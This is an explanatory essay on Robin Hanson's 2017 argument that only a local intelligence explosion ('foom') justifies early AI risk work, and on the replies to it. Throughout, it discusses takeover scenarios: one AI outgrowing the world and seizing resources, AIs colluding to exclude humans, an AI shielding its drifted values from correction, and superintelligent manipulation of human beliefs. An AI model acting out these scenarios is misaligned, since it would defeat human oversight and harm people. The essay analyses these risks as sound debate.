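# Robin Hanson's "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now" (2017): the argument and the replies to it

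## What Hanson argued in 2017 and the dispute behind it

"Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now" is a blog post by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked as an AI researcher for nine years. It is about when society should start working on the danger that future machines much smarter than people will escape human control and destroy humanity. Much of that work is called *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Hanson argued that people outside AI projects have little reason to work on it far in advance unless they expect *foom*, a scenario in which one initially small AI system improves so much within hours to months that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He thought foom was unlikely. He published the post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on 3 August 2017, according to *Our Future*,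 a collection of his posts on Arjun Panickssery's website.

Foom is also called a *local intelligence explosion*. "Local" means that the fast growth happens inside one project or team rather than across the whole economy. Most of the dispute is about whether the growth would be local in this sense.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson first debated this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who shared the blog with him at the time. They wrote alternating posts, mostly in November and December, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

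Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would differ from earlier sources of progress, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next. Natural selection had produced brains and brains had produced technology, but technology had not yet begun to rebuild the brain, so whatever did the improving stayed nearly the same while its products accumulated. He compared the change to reinvesting the returns on a bond. With a constant investment, returns add up in a straight line, *y = mt*. With reinvestment, they grow in proportion to the existing total, *dy/dt = my*, giving the exponential curve *y = e^(mt)*. Human technology already grew roughly exponentially with unimproved brains behind it, and Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if growth followed the same curve once computers that were themselves improving did the research. Either the improvements would fail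 to yield further improvements and the process would peter out, or it would "go FOOM". Steady growth between these extremes would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also allowed that a slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, and that the extra computing power could tip it into rapid growth, much as adding uranium to a pile can make it go critical.

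Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. He wrote that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually still ordinary exponential growth. Growth becomes infinite in a model that includes only two of those factors and leaves out everything that slows them down. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, who from 1962 tried to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should fare so differently.

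The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), tried to answer on Yudkowsky's behalf. He suggested that writing might take up 2% of the work of research, so a better word processor can speed research only a little, whereas the thinking inside an AI might make up 90%. But the other 10% could then become the bottleneck unless the AI improved that too, and Häggström was unsure that Yudkowsky had settled the matter. He leaned somewhat towards Yudkowsky, and attributed much of the disagreement to different styles of reasoning, with Hanson extending past trends and Yudkowsky working out consequences from mechanisms.

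By December 2008 Hanson had concluded that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". If AI developers share standards and software, and their systems improve mainly by accumulating knowledge, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. To get far ahead, a project would need a long run of private insights into *architecture*, the overall design of a mind. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it about a millionfold, but Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough. He guessed that a takeover from a standing start required growth of over twenty orders of magnitude within about a week.

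Yudkowsky did not accept that description of his view. He expected an AI to reach the critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and improve further after that. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years rather than a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy difficult but hardly unheard of. The "hours to months" in Hanson's 2017 post is therefore a narrower window than the one Yudkowsky defended, and someone who expects a secret two-year takeoff would not strictly meet Hanson's definition but would share nearly all of the worry.

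In 2008, nine years before Hanson called foom the main reason for concern, Yudkowsky raised a worry about AI that depended on neither locality nor foom. He pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. If the group did race ahead, and had no built-in regard for people, its members could agree among themselves to cut humans out. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace with one another, and that exterminating humans while preserving those institutions would be far from easy.

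Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 for a live debate at Jane Street, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky led the audience vote 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it, with many more people undecided. Hanson told the audience there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right and that "somebody ought to be working on that chance", a concession that is easy to forget when reading the later post. He objected to people treating Yudkowsky's scenario as the most likely future.

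### Why he came back to it

In 2017 Hanson was revising his book *The Age of Em* for paperback. The book describes an economy run by ems, his term for whole-brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. His announcement, *Age of Em Paperback*, lists "Foom" among the few new sections.

The other reason was the growth of the field. When Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued, few people talked about AI risk. By 2017 it had become "something of an industry", with more activity than Hanson could follow, and many people called it one of the most effective things an altruist could work on. Yet when he looked for the reason behind the urgency, he still found foom, and almost no recent discussion of how likely it was. He complained that even the philosopher Nick Bostrom basically just assumed foom in *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject. Hanson's review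 of that book, reprinted in *Our Future*, is slightly more generous. In it he says that Bostrom mentioned a few factors that might raise or lower the chances of foom but gave no argument for expecting it. Hanson made a similar complaint about the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in his review *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017). Tegmark denied that the book's main argument depended on foom.

### The argument of the post

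Hanson starts from organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet they remain largely under control, and "none have so far destroyed the world". He thought AI that improved gradually would be a similar case. He did not number his premises, but they come out roughly like this:

1. Those who build a system bear most of the loss if it escapes their control. They lose what they invested in it, and they face liability and retaliation from everyone else. They therefore have their own reasons to manage it well, and outsiders need not pay much attention to how they do it.
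2. Law, competition, social norms and politics restrain organisations that go rogue. Outsiders do not have to approve each action beforehand or inspect anybody's motives.
3. People know very little yet about the designs and motivations of future AI systems, so most problems can wait until they appear.
4. Foom would put one system beyond the reach of law, competition, norms and politics. Safety would then depend much more on the design from which that system started.

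The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Hanson listed ways to restrain a rogue organisation. Someone it harms can take the organisation, or its owners and managers, to court. Those who feel hurt can deal with it less. Bystanders may also punish it for breaking informal norms, and their associates reward them for doing so. Political coalitions can shut it out and then use governments against it. Outsiders also have some influence inside it, through elections, boards of directors and voting stock.

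AI safety proposals of the time looked quite different. Hanson mentioned kill switches, prior approval for an AI's actions, and motivational systems that would make AIs want to help humanity. He thought people mostly manage without the last two when they deal with organisations.

Hanson acknowledged that the usual methods have failed to prevent wars, revolutions, theft and lies, and that new kinds of AI might harm people outside the organisation that introduced them. He proposed dealing with such harms as they came up, since the systems in question might be decades or centuries away. In his October 2017 follow-up post, *An Outside View of AI Control*, he estimated that human-level AI was several centuries away unless ems came first. He added that people a thousand years ago might have thought hard about how to control complex firms and government agencies, but it would have done them little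 good.

Foom undermines more than the outside restraints on AI builders. Liability and retaliation deter a careless builder only while courts and rivals can still act, and they couldn't act against a system stronger than everyone else combined. The builders would still be harmed by their own mistake, but they would no longer have to consider how others might respond, and the rest of the world would be harmed too.

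Yudkowsky's 2008 account of a typical foom explains why the starting design would matter so much. Researchers with only a shallow understanding build an AI that begins to improve itself haphazardly. Some changes make it more capable but also shift its values. Eventually it becomes clever enough to protect whatever values it then has from further change. Hanson, summarising the position he opposed, noted that on this account the values an AI shows while weak reveal little about its values when strong. Waiting to see what goes wrong would then be no use, because the warning would come at almost the same time as the takeover.

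### What counts as foom

In the scenario Hanson described in 2017, a single AI system starts with a small supporting team, and both have tiny resources on a global scale. The team finds and applies a big innovation in the system's architecture, by which he meant any discrete change with large consequences. The system then performs so much better that the team and the AI together quickly find several related innovations, each of which improves it again. Hanson allowed that, instead of this chain of discoveries, the system might reach a natural threshold or an economy of scale, so that a somewhat larger system has abilities far out of proportion to its size. Meanwhile, the rest of the world, including every other AI team, improves much less.

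The system only has to become more effective than the rest of the world combined at one key task, and Hanson suggested two. One is theft, which means taking resources from others while stopping them from taking its own. The other is innovation, which means making itself better at a wide range of mental work. Either advantage lets it gather resources quickly until it has, in effect, taken over the world. Hanson compared the system to the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team had also been able to use the bomb to conquer everyone else.

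For Hanson, believing in foom means believing that a team small on a global scale could quickly become vastly better at improving its own abilities than everyone else combined, including similar AI teams. He distinguished this from other beliefs that often accompany it. A person can expect machines to become far smarter than humans, expect this to happen soon, and expect a world full of smart machines to grow and innovate much faster than today's, all without believing in foom.

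He held some of these beliefs himself. In the October post he estimated that an economy run by AI might double every month, compared with around every fifteen years for the world economy at the time. Few people who worry about AI expect faster growth than that for the world as a whole. But based on the history of innovation, he doubted that one project could keep so much of the gain to itself.

### How far the conclusion reaches

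The title makes a stronger claim than the text. Hanson wrote that if foom "might happen soon", then it "could make more sense" for people outside AI projects to worry now about controlling a rogue AI. His argument therefore also depends on timing. The post gives no clear reason to start today if foom is quite likely but three hundred years away.

His conclusion also concerns society, as distinct from the projects that build AI. Organisations that introduce new systems "should indeed consider their risks", he wrote, and he had no quarrel with a developer who spends heavily on keeping control of its own product, but he asked why anybody else should. In his final sentence he claimed only that thinking foom improbable "can imply a much lower social value" for present-day work on the problem. He put no figure on the probability or the value. A small chance of losing everything can still justify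 a good deal of work, as he had more or less granted at Jane Street, so his conclusion is compatible with finding foom improbable and wanting to prepare for it anyway.

Hanson named one reason for early work besides foom. Each generation slowly loses control of the world to the next. Older people can save for a comfortable retirement, but they no longer rule, and wills and contracts have never been enough to change that. Some people find this unacceptable when the successors are machines, and want today's humans to keep firm control over every later generation, biological or robotic. They worry about *value drift*, the gradual movement of later generations away from the values of earlier ones. Hanson accepted that this could motivate work on AI now, but he thought the problem "very hard, and not obviously worth solving". His wording makes the ambition sound grander than it need be, since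 a person might want only to make sure that the future contains something humans would recognise as worthwhile.

On 4 August, the day after publication, Hanson added a Twitter poll to the post on why AI risk should be a priority now. The three answers were foom, in which one AI takes over the world; value drift, in which the default future has bad values; and collapse, in which property rights fail. The third answer goes beyond the two reasons in the post and is close to what Yudkowsky had warned of in 2008. In October Hanson reported that foom was his followers' main choice. These followers were self-selected, and many presumably knew of his long argument with Yudkowsky, so the result is weak evidence about what people working on AI risk believed.

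It also bears less on his thesis than it might seem to. Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) listed grounds for early work that do not require a local explosion. Hanson replied in the comments that by the main reason for concern he meant the best arguments, and that he was not trying to classify people by motive. Dai pointed out that a poll on motives had made this hard to see. On Hanson's reading, a survey in which every AI safety researcher gave some other reason would not refute the post, but a single good argument for starting early without foom would.

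## Why Hanson expected gradual progress, and how the forecast stands

Hanson expected innovation in AI to come mostly in small steps, no single team to get far ahead of the rest, and human-level AI to take centuries unless ems came first. A person could accept any one of these views without the others. He gave most of his reasons in a September 2019 interview with Asya Bergal and Robert Long. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, published the interview as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

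### Small steps

*Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Hanson thought citations were among the best measures of it. In every academic field, most papers get few citations, and the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. This is just as true in mathematics, where people like to think that a few powerful results matter most. He thought the wider literature on innovation also showed mostly gradual progress. The best locomotives, for example, have improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps account for a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect.

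Citations are an odd measure of how lumpy progress is, because they record how researchers share out credit. Hanson remarked that one might have expected lumpiness to vary by field, and that perhaps it does in some deeper sense. A measure that comes out the same for every field can't show whether AI is unusual.

Hanson thought intelligence had the same structure as innovation. He expected most of a mind's value, like that of any toolkit, to lie in its many specialised tools. He compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines in which 100 lines take up 90% of the running time. Because a brain does its work in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A scientist could then understand nearly all of the visible brain and still lack most of what makes it work. On this view, no single discovery could give a machine general intelligence.

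Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human species, which he thought had gained a great deal from a better brain design than the chimpanzee's. Hanson deferred to research on cultural evolution, according to which a human raised without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. On this account, humans pulled ahead of other species because they could accumulate what others had learned. To do that, they needed only modest improvements on chimpanzees' ability to watch closely, copy movements and control their hands and voices. This explanation involves no great leap in design, but it still includes a threshold past which modest improvements let one species take over the planet. Hanson's own description of foom allowed for such a threshold. The human case differs from foom mainly in speed, since culture built up across whole populations over many thousands of years.

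### From small steps to a distant date

Hanson based his date on an *outside view*, a forecast drawn from the record of similar past cases instead of a detailed model of the case itself. When asked directly how long human-level AI would take, AI researchers tended to say forty or fifty years. He distrusted this answer, partly because they gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, since they knew its unsolved problems well. If a subfield had covered a tenth of the distance in that time, it would need another 180 years at the same pace. Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several.

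Whether anyone should worry about AI arriving unexpectedly early then depends on how lumpy progress is. Suppose the expected wait is 200 years. If AI depended on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance would be 0.5% in every year, including the next. Hanson thought a chance that high would justify doing something. Over twenty years it adds up to nearly 10%. If progress came in small steps instead, AI would take about 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, and nobody would need to worry about it arriving next year.

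A simple model connects these two cases. It divides the distance into *N* equal steps, each of which takes a random time averaging 200/*N* years. The standard deviation of the total wait is then 200/√*N* years. This is 200 years with one step, as long as the average wait, and 20 years with a hundred steps, which is Hanson's 10%.

But the narrow range is only as reliable as the estimate of two centuries. Having many steps averages out the luck of individual discoveries, but it doesn't correct a mistake about how many steps remain or how fast people will take them. If more money and computing power speed up the work, AI can arrive very early without any lump. Hanson acknowledged part of this when he said that past progress is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay much the same.

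Bergal asked Hanson about forecasts based on the growth of computing power. He replied that computers had passed the power of a cockroach's brain long ago, and a mouse's more recently, but still couldn't do what those animals do. He said more computing power would be enough only if existing machine learning could do nearly everything when scaled up, and he did not think it could.

### Fast growth shared across the economy

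Hanson expected gradual progress in AI, but he also thought economic growth could become very fast. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he expected the world economy to enter a transition within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months. On his figures, today's economy grows by about 5% a year, whereas one that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold. Hanson noted that the doubling time of a fully automated factory was already only a few months. He thought that another, still faster phase might begin within a year or two of the first.

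Hanson expected this growth to be shared, as it was after the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He wrote that each of those may have come from a single underlying innovation, but that large parts of the world at the time grew together. These are only three cases, and they are less comforting than he made them sound. Industry began in one part of Europe, and the countries that had it early conquered much of the rest of the world before it had factories.

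For foom to happen, one venture would have to keep its key innovation from everyone else throughout the explosion. Its system would have to manage the internal coordination problems that come with enormous size, and it would have to be a full agent with its own plans rather than a tool. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson added that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies long kept secret in one project are each quite rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. A commenter objected that the first two probably go together, because a system able to improve itself would also tend to progress in jumps. If they always went together, the chance would rise to one in a hundred.

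### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, two months after Hanson's post on foom, Yudkowsky thought that new evidence supported his side. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games or hand-built features. Within three days it was better than any person. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) made three points about it. First, the designers had discarded centuries of human knowledge of the game and ended up with a stronger player, which suggested that architecture mattered more than Hanson allowed. Second, one laboratory had done this without parts supplied by a large market of other firms. Third, in about two years computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, with no self-improvement in Yudkowsky's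 sense. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

Yudkowsky also granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo Zero was nothing like a general AI. Hanson focused on this, replying that programmers already had many simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Broadly capable software combines such tools in complicated ways, and most of the work goes into managing the complexity. He doubted that discovering one last tool would ever put its owners ahead of everyone else, though he agreed that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

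He had made a related argument in *How Different AGI Software*, after an earlier advance in Go. He argued that a firm can do well from one secret innovation, but a nation depends on so many innovations that shutting out foreign ideas would hurt it badly. Hanson thought human-level AI would need abilities as broad as a nation's, so he expected a great many teams to build it, probably across many firms, with much sharing and no one far ahead. He wanted to see a formal dataset of software projects showing that some kinds of AI improve in larger and more general jumps than other software before he changed his mind.

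In 2019 Hanson suggested another test, in which researchers would vary a system's architecture and the effort put into it separately, and measure how much each mattered. A better architecture that improved performance by 10% would be useful but would not change the forecast, while one that made a system ten or a hundred times better could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others. He also said that evidence of a major difference in design between the brains of humans and other primates would influence him.

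Large language models, which learn to predict text, are a better test than Go because they do many different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, commented on Yudkowsky's post that the same points could be made about GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. A simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs. Hanson conceded some of this in *Foom Update* (2022), writing that the new systems suggested that architecture substantially influenced performance, though he did not think the influence was obviously larger than in earlier AI.

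These models are evidence against Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large collection of specialised tools. They are weaker evidence against his view that progress comes in small steps, because developers improved them through a long series of larger and better-trained versions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says AI has become a bit more useful every month for years, "gradually but relentlessly". According to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every seven months, or perhaps every three on the most recent data. Smooth progress can still be very fast, since even the slower rate multiplies the length by about 380 in five years, enough to turn a one-hour task into more than two months of full-time work.

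### The forecast of centuries

In 2019 Hanson told Bergal and Long that the whole issue was how plausible it was that the techniques then in use would produce broad human-level AI within twenty years. He said he would be very surprised to hear any researcher with wide experience of AI say it was nearly there. 80,000 Hours reported that by early 2026 many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

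In *AI #195* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers, or AI able to do all remote work, might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed them down, though they also might not. Even if this forecast is wrong by years, that would not help Hanson much. The philosopher Toby Ord is much more cautious. He thinks human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), but a decade is still a small fraction of the wait Hanson expected.

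Human-level AI has not arrived across the board, so nobody can say that Hanson's forecast has strictly failed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* cites AI's continued struggles to run a business and lists four reasons why long timelines are still possible. But Hanson's argument for waiting required an early arrival to be very improbable, and the evidence no longer reasonably supports that. He had also pointed out that excitement about automation had surged roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, each time with impressive demonstrations and each time too early. That was a fair reason for doubt in 2019, but it is much weaker now that AI systems do a good deal of paid work.

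### Has self-improvement begun?

In 2022 Hanson gave another reason to doubt foom, writing that the large models of the time had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". By 2026 it was doubtful whether this was still true of large models. 80,000 Hours listed AI "maybe" having started to build itself among that year's main developments.

In a note added to his 2023 post, Hanson accepted for the sake of argument that a text-predicting model might equal human performance. He wrote that the model would also need to be very good at designing and testing alternative architectures before it could even try to foom, and that it might still fail.

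Even if AI comes to do all the research, growth need not explode. Let *E* be the total research effort so far, and suppose that every doubling of *E* produces *r* doublings in software quality. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to software quality, so *dE/dt* is proportional to *E^r*. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The dispute over a software-driven explosion is largely about the value of *r* and whether a shortage of computers for experiments would slow progress.

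In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) thought that AI able to do human researchers' work would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reported a warning from the economist Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't start an explosion, but he finds the possibility credible. The writer Ramez Naam is more doubtful. He argued that no explosion was imminent in a September 2026 guest post, which Smith (2026) recalled in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion*.

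Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect a slower path. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a new species. Part of the reasoning, explained in *Lab vs. Life*, is that developers can learn some lessons only when people use a technology, and that making products and finding users takes time. This fits Hanson's view that innovation comes mainly from detailed practice. It applies less well to AI research, since a developer can test a better training method in its own data centre without waiting for customers.

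Most of these disagreements are about how fast AI will improve. An explosion shared among several companies and countries would be close to what Hanson predicted for the world economy, though he expected it much later.

### How far ahead is the leader?

Hanson's forecast that no single team would pull far ahead has held up best. In 2022 he noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and this was still true of the leading released models in November 2026. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability. Astra trailed Fable by three points on the index from Artificial Analysis, another testing firm.

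The rest of the field seems to be further behind. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) assumed that closed American models had a large lead in capabilities, which would put them well ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The frontier is therefore held by a handful of firms, far fewer than the great many teams Hanson had in mind. These firms are also larger than the team in Hanson's foom scenario, which starts out tiny.

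People also disagree about how much developers share. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions both men made in their 2008 debate, and readers argued about the results. One commenter gave Yudkowsky a point because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch without reusing what earlier ones learned, which would be surprising if Hanson were right that AI systems improve by pooling their knowledge.

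Published scores can't settle the question of locality, partly because companies don't release everything they have. A lead in time also becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead has twice the capability of its nearest rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, or about 8,000 times the rival's capability. Rivals could keep the gap from growing by copying the leader faster as its progress accelerates, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how long the leader can keep its methods secret.

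## When to start: replies that urgency does not need foom

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that anything as large as AI would at some point be worth a fair bit of effort, but that "probably now isn't the right time". Several critics who doubted foom, or took no position on it, still wanted to start work at once.

### The case for waiting

Hanson gave two reasons for waiting that apply to almost any distant problem. People will know more about it later, and they can have more to spend. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) he wrote that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, for example, a fund grows to about 4.3 times its original value in thirty years. If researchers' pay rises only with inflation, a donor who waits that long can hire more than four times as many of them, and they can study systems that exist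 by then.

Hanson thought that useful safety work nearly always needed a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a given pipe burst or strut broke, then consider pairs of failures, and change the design where the results look worst. They do this before anything has gone wrong, and most of the failures never happen, but they have a specific design to examine. In 2019 Hanson thought that people worried about advanced AI had only an abstract description of it.

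Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said it would have been silly to found a field to study these problems then, because a field is worth building only shortly before people need it. In *AI Risk, Again* he used the year 1500 instead, when people could have done little to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century.

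The comparison is persuasive only if AI is centuries away. If AI is twenty years away, a fairer comparison is with physicists in 1925, twenty years before Hiroshima. That comparison doesn't clearly favour early work either, because nobody in 1925 knew that a uranium nucleus could split. Even when a technology is close, early work helps only if people already have some idea of what they are preparing for.

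Hanson also worried about false alarms. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, he said, so the public may not believe them when the right time comes. He thought AI risk had the same problem, made worse by 100,000 excited fans whom the 100 experts couldn't control. In computer security, by contrast, he saw experts giving careful warnings without a crowd of excited fans. By his own account, though, most firms ignore those experts, so it isn't obvious that AI risk experts would get more done without the fans.

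Hanson still supported some effort, because somebody has to think about a problem to notice when it is time to work on it. He thought that 100 people would probably be enough, that a dozen could be fine, and that even 10 might be enough for abstract thinking about what could go wrong. He also suggested that it might be time to set up a system for tracking progress, so that others would know when to begin. He was more bothered that AI risk took up so much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future, and he wanted them to explore many other scenarios.

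### Wei Dai's four reasons

Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of alignment, drafted a reply in August 2017, the month of Hanson's post. It stayed in a drafts folder until 2019. Dai was answering Hanson's statement in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that foom was "still the main reason for society to be concerned", and offered four others:

- Property rights may fail once AIs are far more capable than people. An intelligence explosion shared across the world would then be little safer than a local one.
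- Alignment is an extra requirement on a design, and it is probably expensive both to build in and to run. If the first human-level AIs lack it, aligned ones will find it hard to catch up and compete.
- AIs' control of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by human ones. Human values could end up with a very small share of the universe before anyone has solved the problem, even if property rights hold.
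- Superintelligent AIs could probably change people's beliefs and values through propaganda, cults or clever philosophical arguments. Dai did not see how people could protect their minds without an equally capable AI on their side.

Failed property rights and manipulation would make gradual AI more dangerous, but that alone doesn't establish when work should start. Dai's case for urgency also required that the remedy take a long time. Hanson likewise thought that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's scenario gave a reason to expect bad consequences, but not a reason to act far ahead.

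The cost of adding alignment late bears more directly on when to start. Hanson had accepted part of this point in *An Outside View of AI Control*, where he wrote that design features become harder to change as they become entrenched. He thought people could still change them at great expense if control mattered enough. Dai worried that competition would stop them, because a firm that makes such a change alone can lose customers to rivals even when the change is worth its cost to society.

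A commenter on Dai's post distinguished basic control of an AI from giving it the right values. Nobody wants a completely uncontrollable AI, so developers will work on basic control as part of ordinary design. Giving an AI the right values is probably much harder. If so, commercial incentives will lead developers to do some of the work but leave the hardest part to people with other motives.

### From foom to timelines

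In the comments on the post, Hanson repeated his case for waiting. Dai replied that when to start depended on a judgement of how hard the problem was, how much warning there would be and how fast tools would improve. Someone could conclude from these factors that it was already time to start, without appealing to foom. Dai cited Christiano as someone who did not think foom highly likely but considered alignment urgent.

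Hanson replied that human-level AI "isn't remotely close", and that he did not believe people who thought they saw signs of it. He added that researchers in most fields ask for more money for their own field, so outsiders should demand better evidence than that. Dai pointed out that Christiano was paying for other people's alignment research with his own money. Dai also asked why Hanson would debate foom at length but not even mention that AI might arrive soon without it.

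When Hanson asked for the best argument that AI was near, Dai admitted not knowing a really good one. Most people relied on intuition or on surveys of AI researchers. Dai quoted Christiano's guess of about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and 35% within twenty. Christiano had stressed his uncertainty. Hanson called the figures "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. The ten years have not yet passed, but such figures no longer look extreme compared with 2026 forecasts.

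Dai's view did not depend on AI being near. Dai thought the safest approaches to alignment seemed to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century or more even if people started immediately. With only ten years' warning, the task would be pretty hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected people to make progress on concrete variations once they could see the systems. Dai asked why they couldn't do both. Nobody has a good way to estimate how long a philosophical problem will take, so Dai's argument is hard to refute or to use in setting a budget.

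By this point the two were mostly disagreeing about *timelines*, meaning forecasts of when AI will be able to do most or all human work, and about how long the preparation would take. Work that takes 30 years can wait if such AI will arrive in 200 years, give or take 20, but it is already late if there is a serious chance of arrival in 15, whether or not one project gets ahead of the others. Hanson accepted something close to this in the AI Impacts interview, where he had no objection to Christiano's research strategies for anyone who assumed that the techniques of 2019 would lead to broad human-level AI within twenty years.

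### Whether later money can replace earlier work

Hanson wrote that solving problems was "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". Several readers doubted this. One compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have worked fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers.

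Under that guess, using base-10 logarithms, a hundred people working for ten years produce 10 × log(100) = 20 units of work, while a thousand people working for one year produce 1 × log(1,000) = 3. Both groups supply 1,000 person-years, but the small group that started early gets nearly seven times as much done. The rule also makes saving look much less attractive. If thirty years of investment growth pays for 432 researchers instead of 100, their output per year rises by only about a third.

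The guess fits a single large project whose members have to coordinate. According to another comment, if alignment needs one breakthrough and many small teams search for it separately, the chance of success might rise roughly in proportion to the number of teams. A late burst of funding could then achieve a good deal.

Dai had a different objection to saving. He argued that in 2019 the field lacked skilled people more than money, and that a researcher who stays away from alignment today doesn't cause another to appear later. A donor who saves until everybody can see the danger will add to a pool of money that is already large. Hanson replied that people must be able to move something, whether they call it resources or talent, or there would be nothing to discuss. That is true, but talent still doesn't grow at 5% a year as invested money can.

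Another commenter argued for working on foom first because more funding could come later. If foom and gradual progress are equally likely, and gradual progress would produce enough visible evidence to raise funding tenfold, then today's donors should spend on foom, since more reluctant donors can pay for the gradual case when it becomes obvious. This argument supports Hanson's title better than it supports Dai's position. It also depends on the later money arriving in time to be useful, which Dai doubted.

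### Tegmark on accidents and Shapira on history

Tegmark gave a reason for early work that applies to powerful technology in general. In passages from *Life 3.0* that Hanson quoted in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Tegmark wrote that people learned from repeated mistakes with fire and came up with extinguishers, alarms and fire departments. This approach works while each accident is small. Once a single accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits, people need to prevent even the first one, which is why society spends more on safety for nuclear reactors than for mousetraps.

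Hanson was not convinced that technology in general was moving in this direction. He thought nuclear power was a particularly bad example, because excessive precautionary regulation had arguably killed it. Even if there were such a trend, he wrote, it would not show that AI could kill everyone the first time anything went wrong. Hanson thought Tegmark had to assume foom to reach that conclusion, though he later reported that Tegmark denied relying on it.

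The nuclear example is better evidence against heavy regulation than against research. Tegmark was calling for investment in safety research, and studying how AI systems fail does not stop anyone from building them. His principle also doesn't require one system to outgrow the rest of the world. If the same flawed system were running in many places, its first serious failure could be very large. Tegmark's comparison with mousetraps doesn't establish how well law and competition would contain such a failure.

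Liron Shapira, who had long shared Yudkowsky's view of AI risk, answered the comparison with 1500 in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). Shapira agreed that control was complicated and that people in 1500 could not have planned for modern organisations. But Shapira argued that those people were not a decade or two away from creating something cleverer than a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking a hundred times faster. They were also unlikely to die out if they failed to control what they created.

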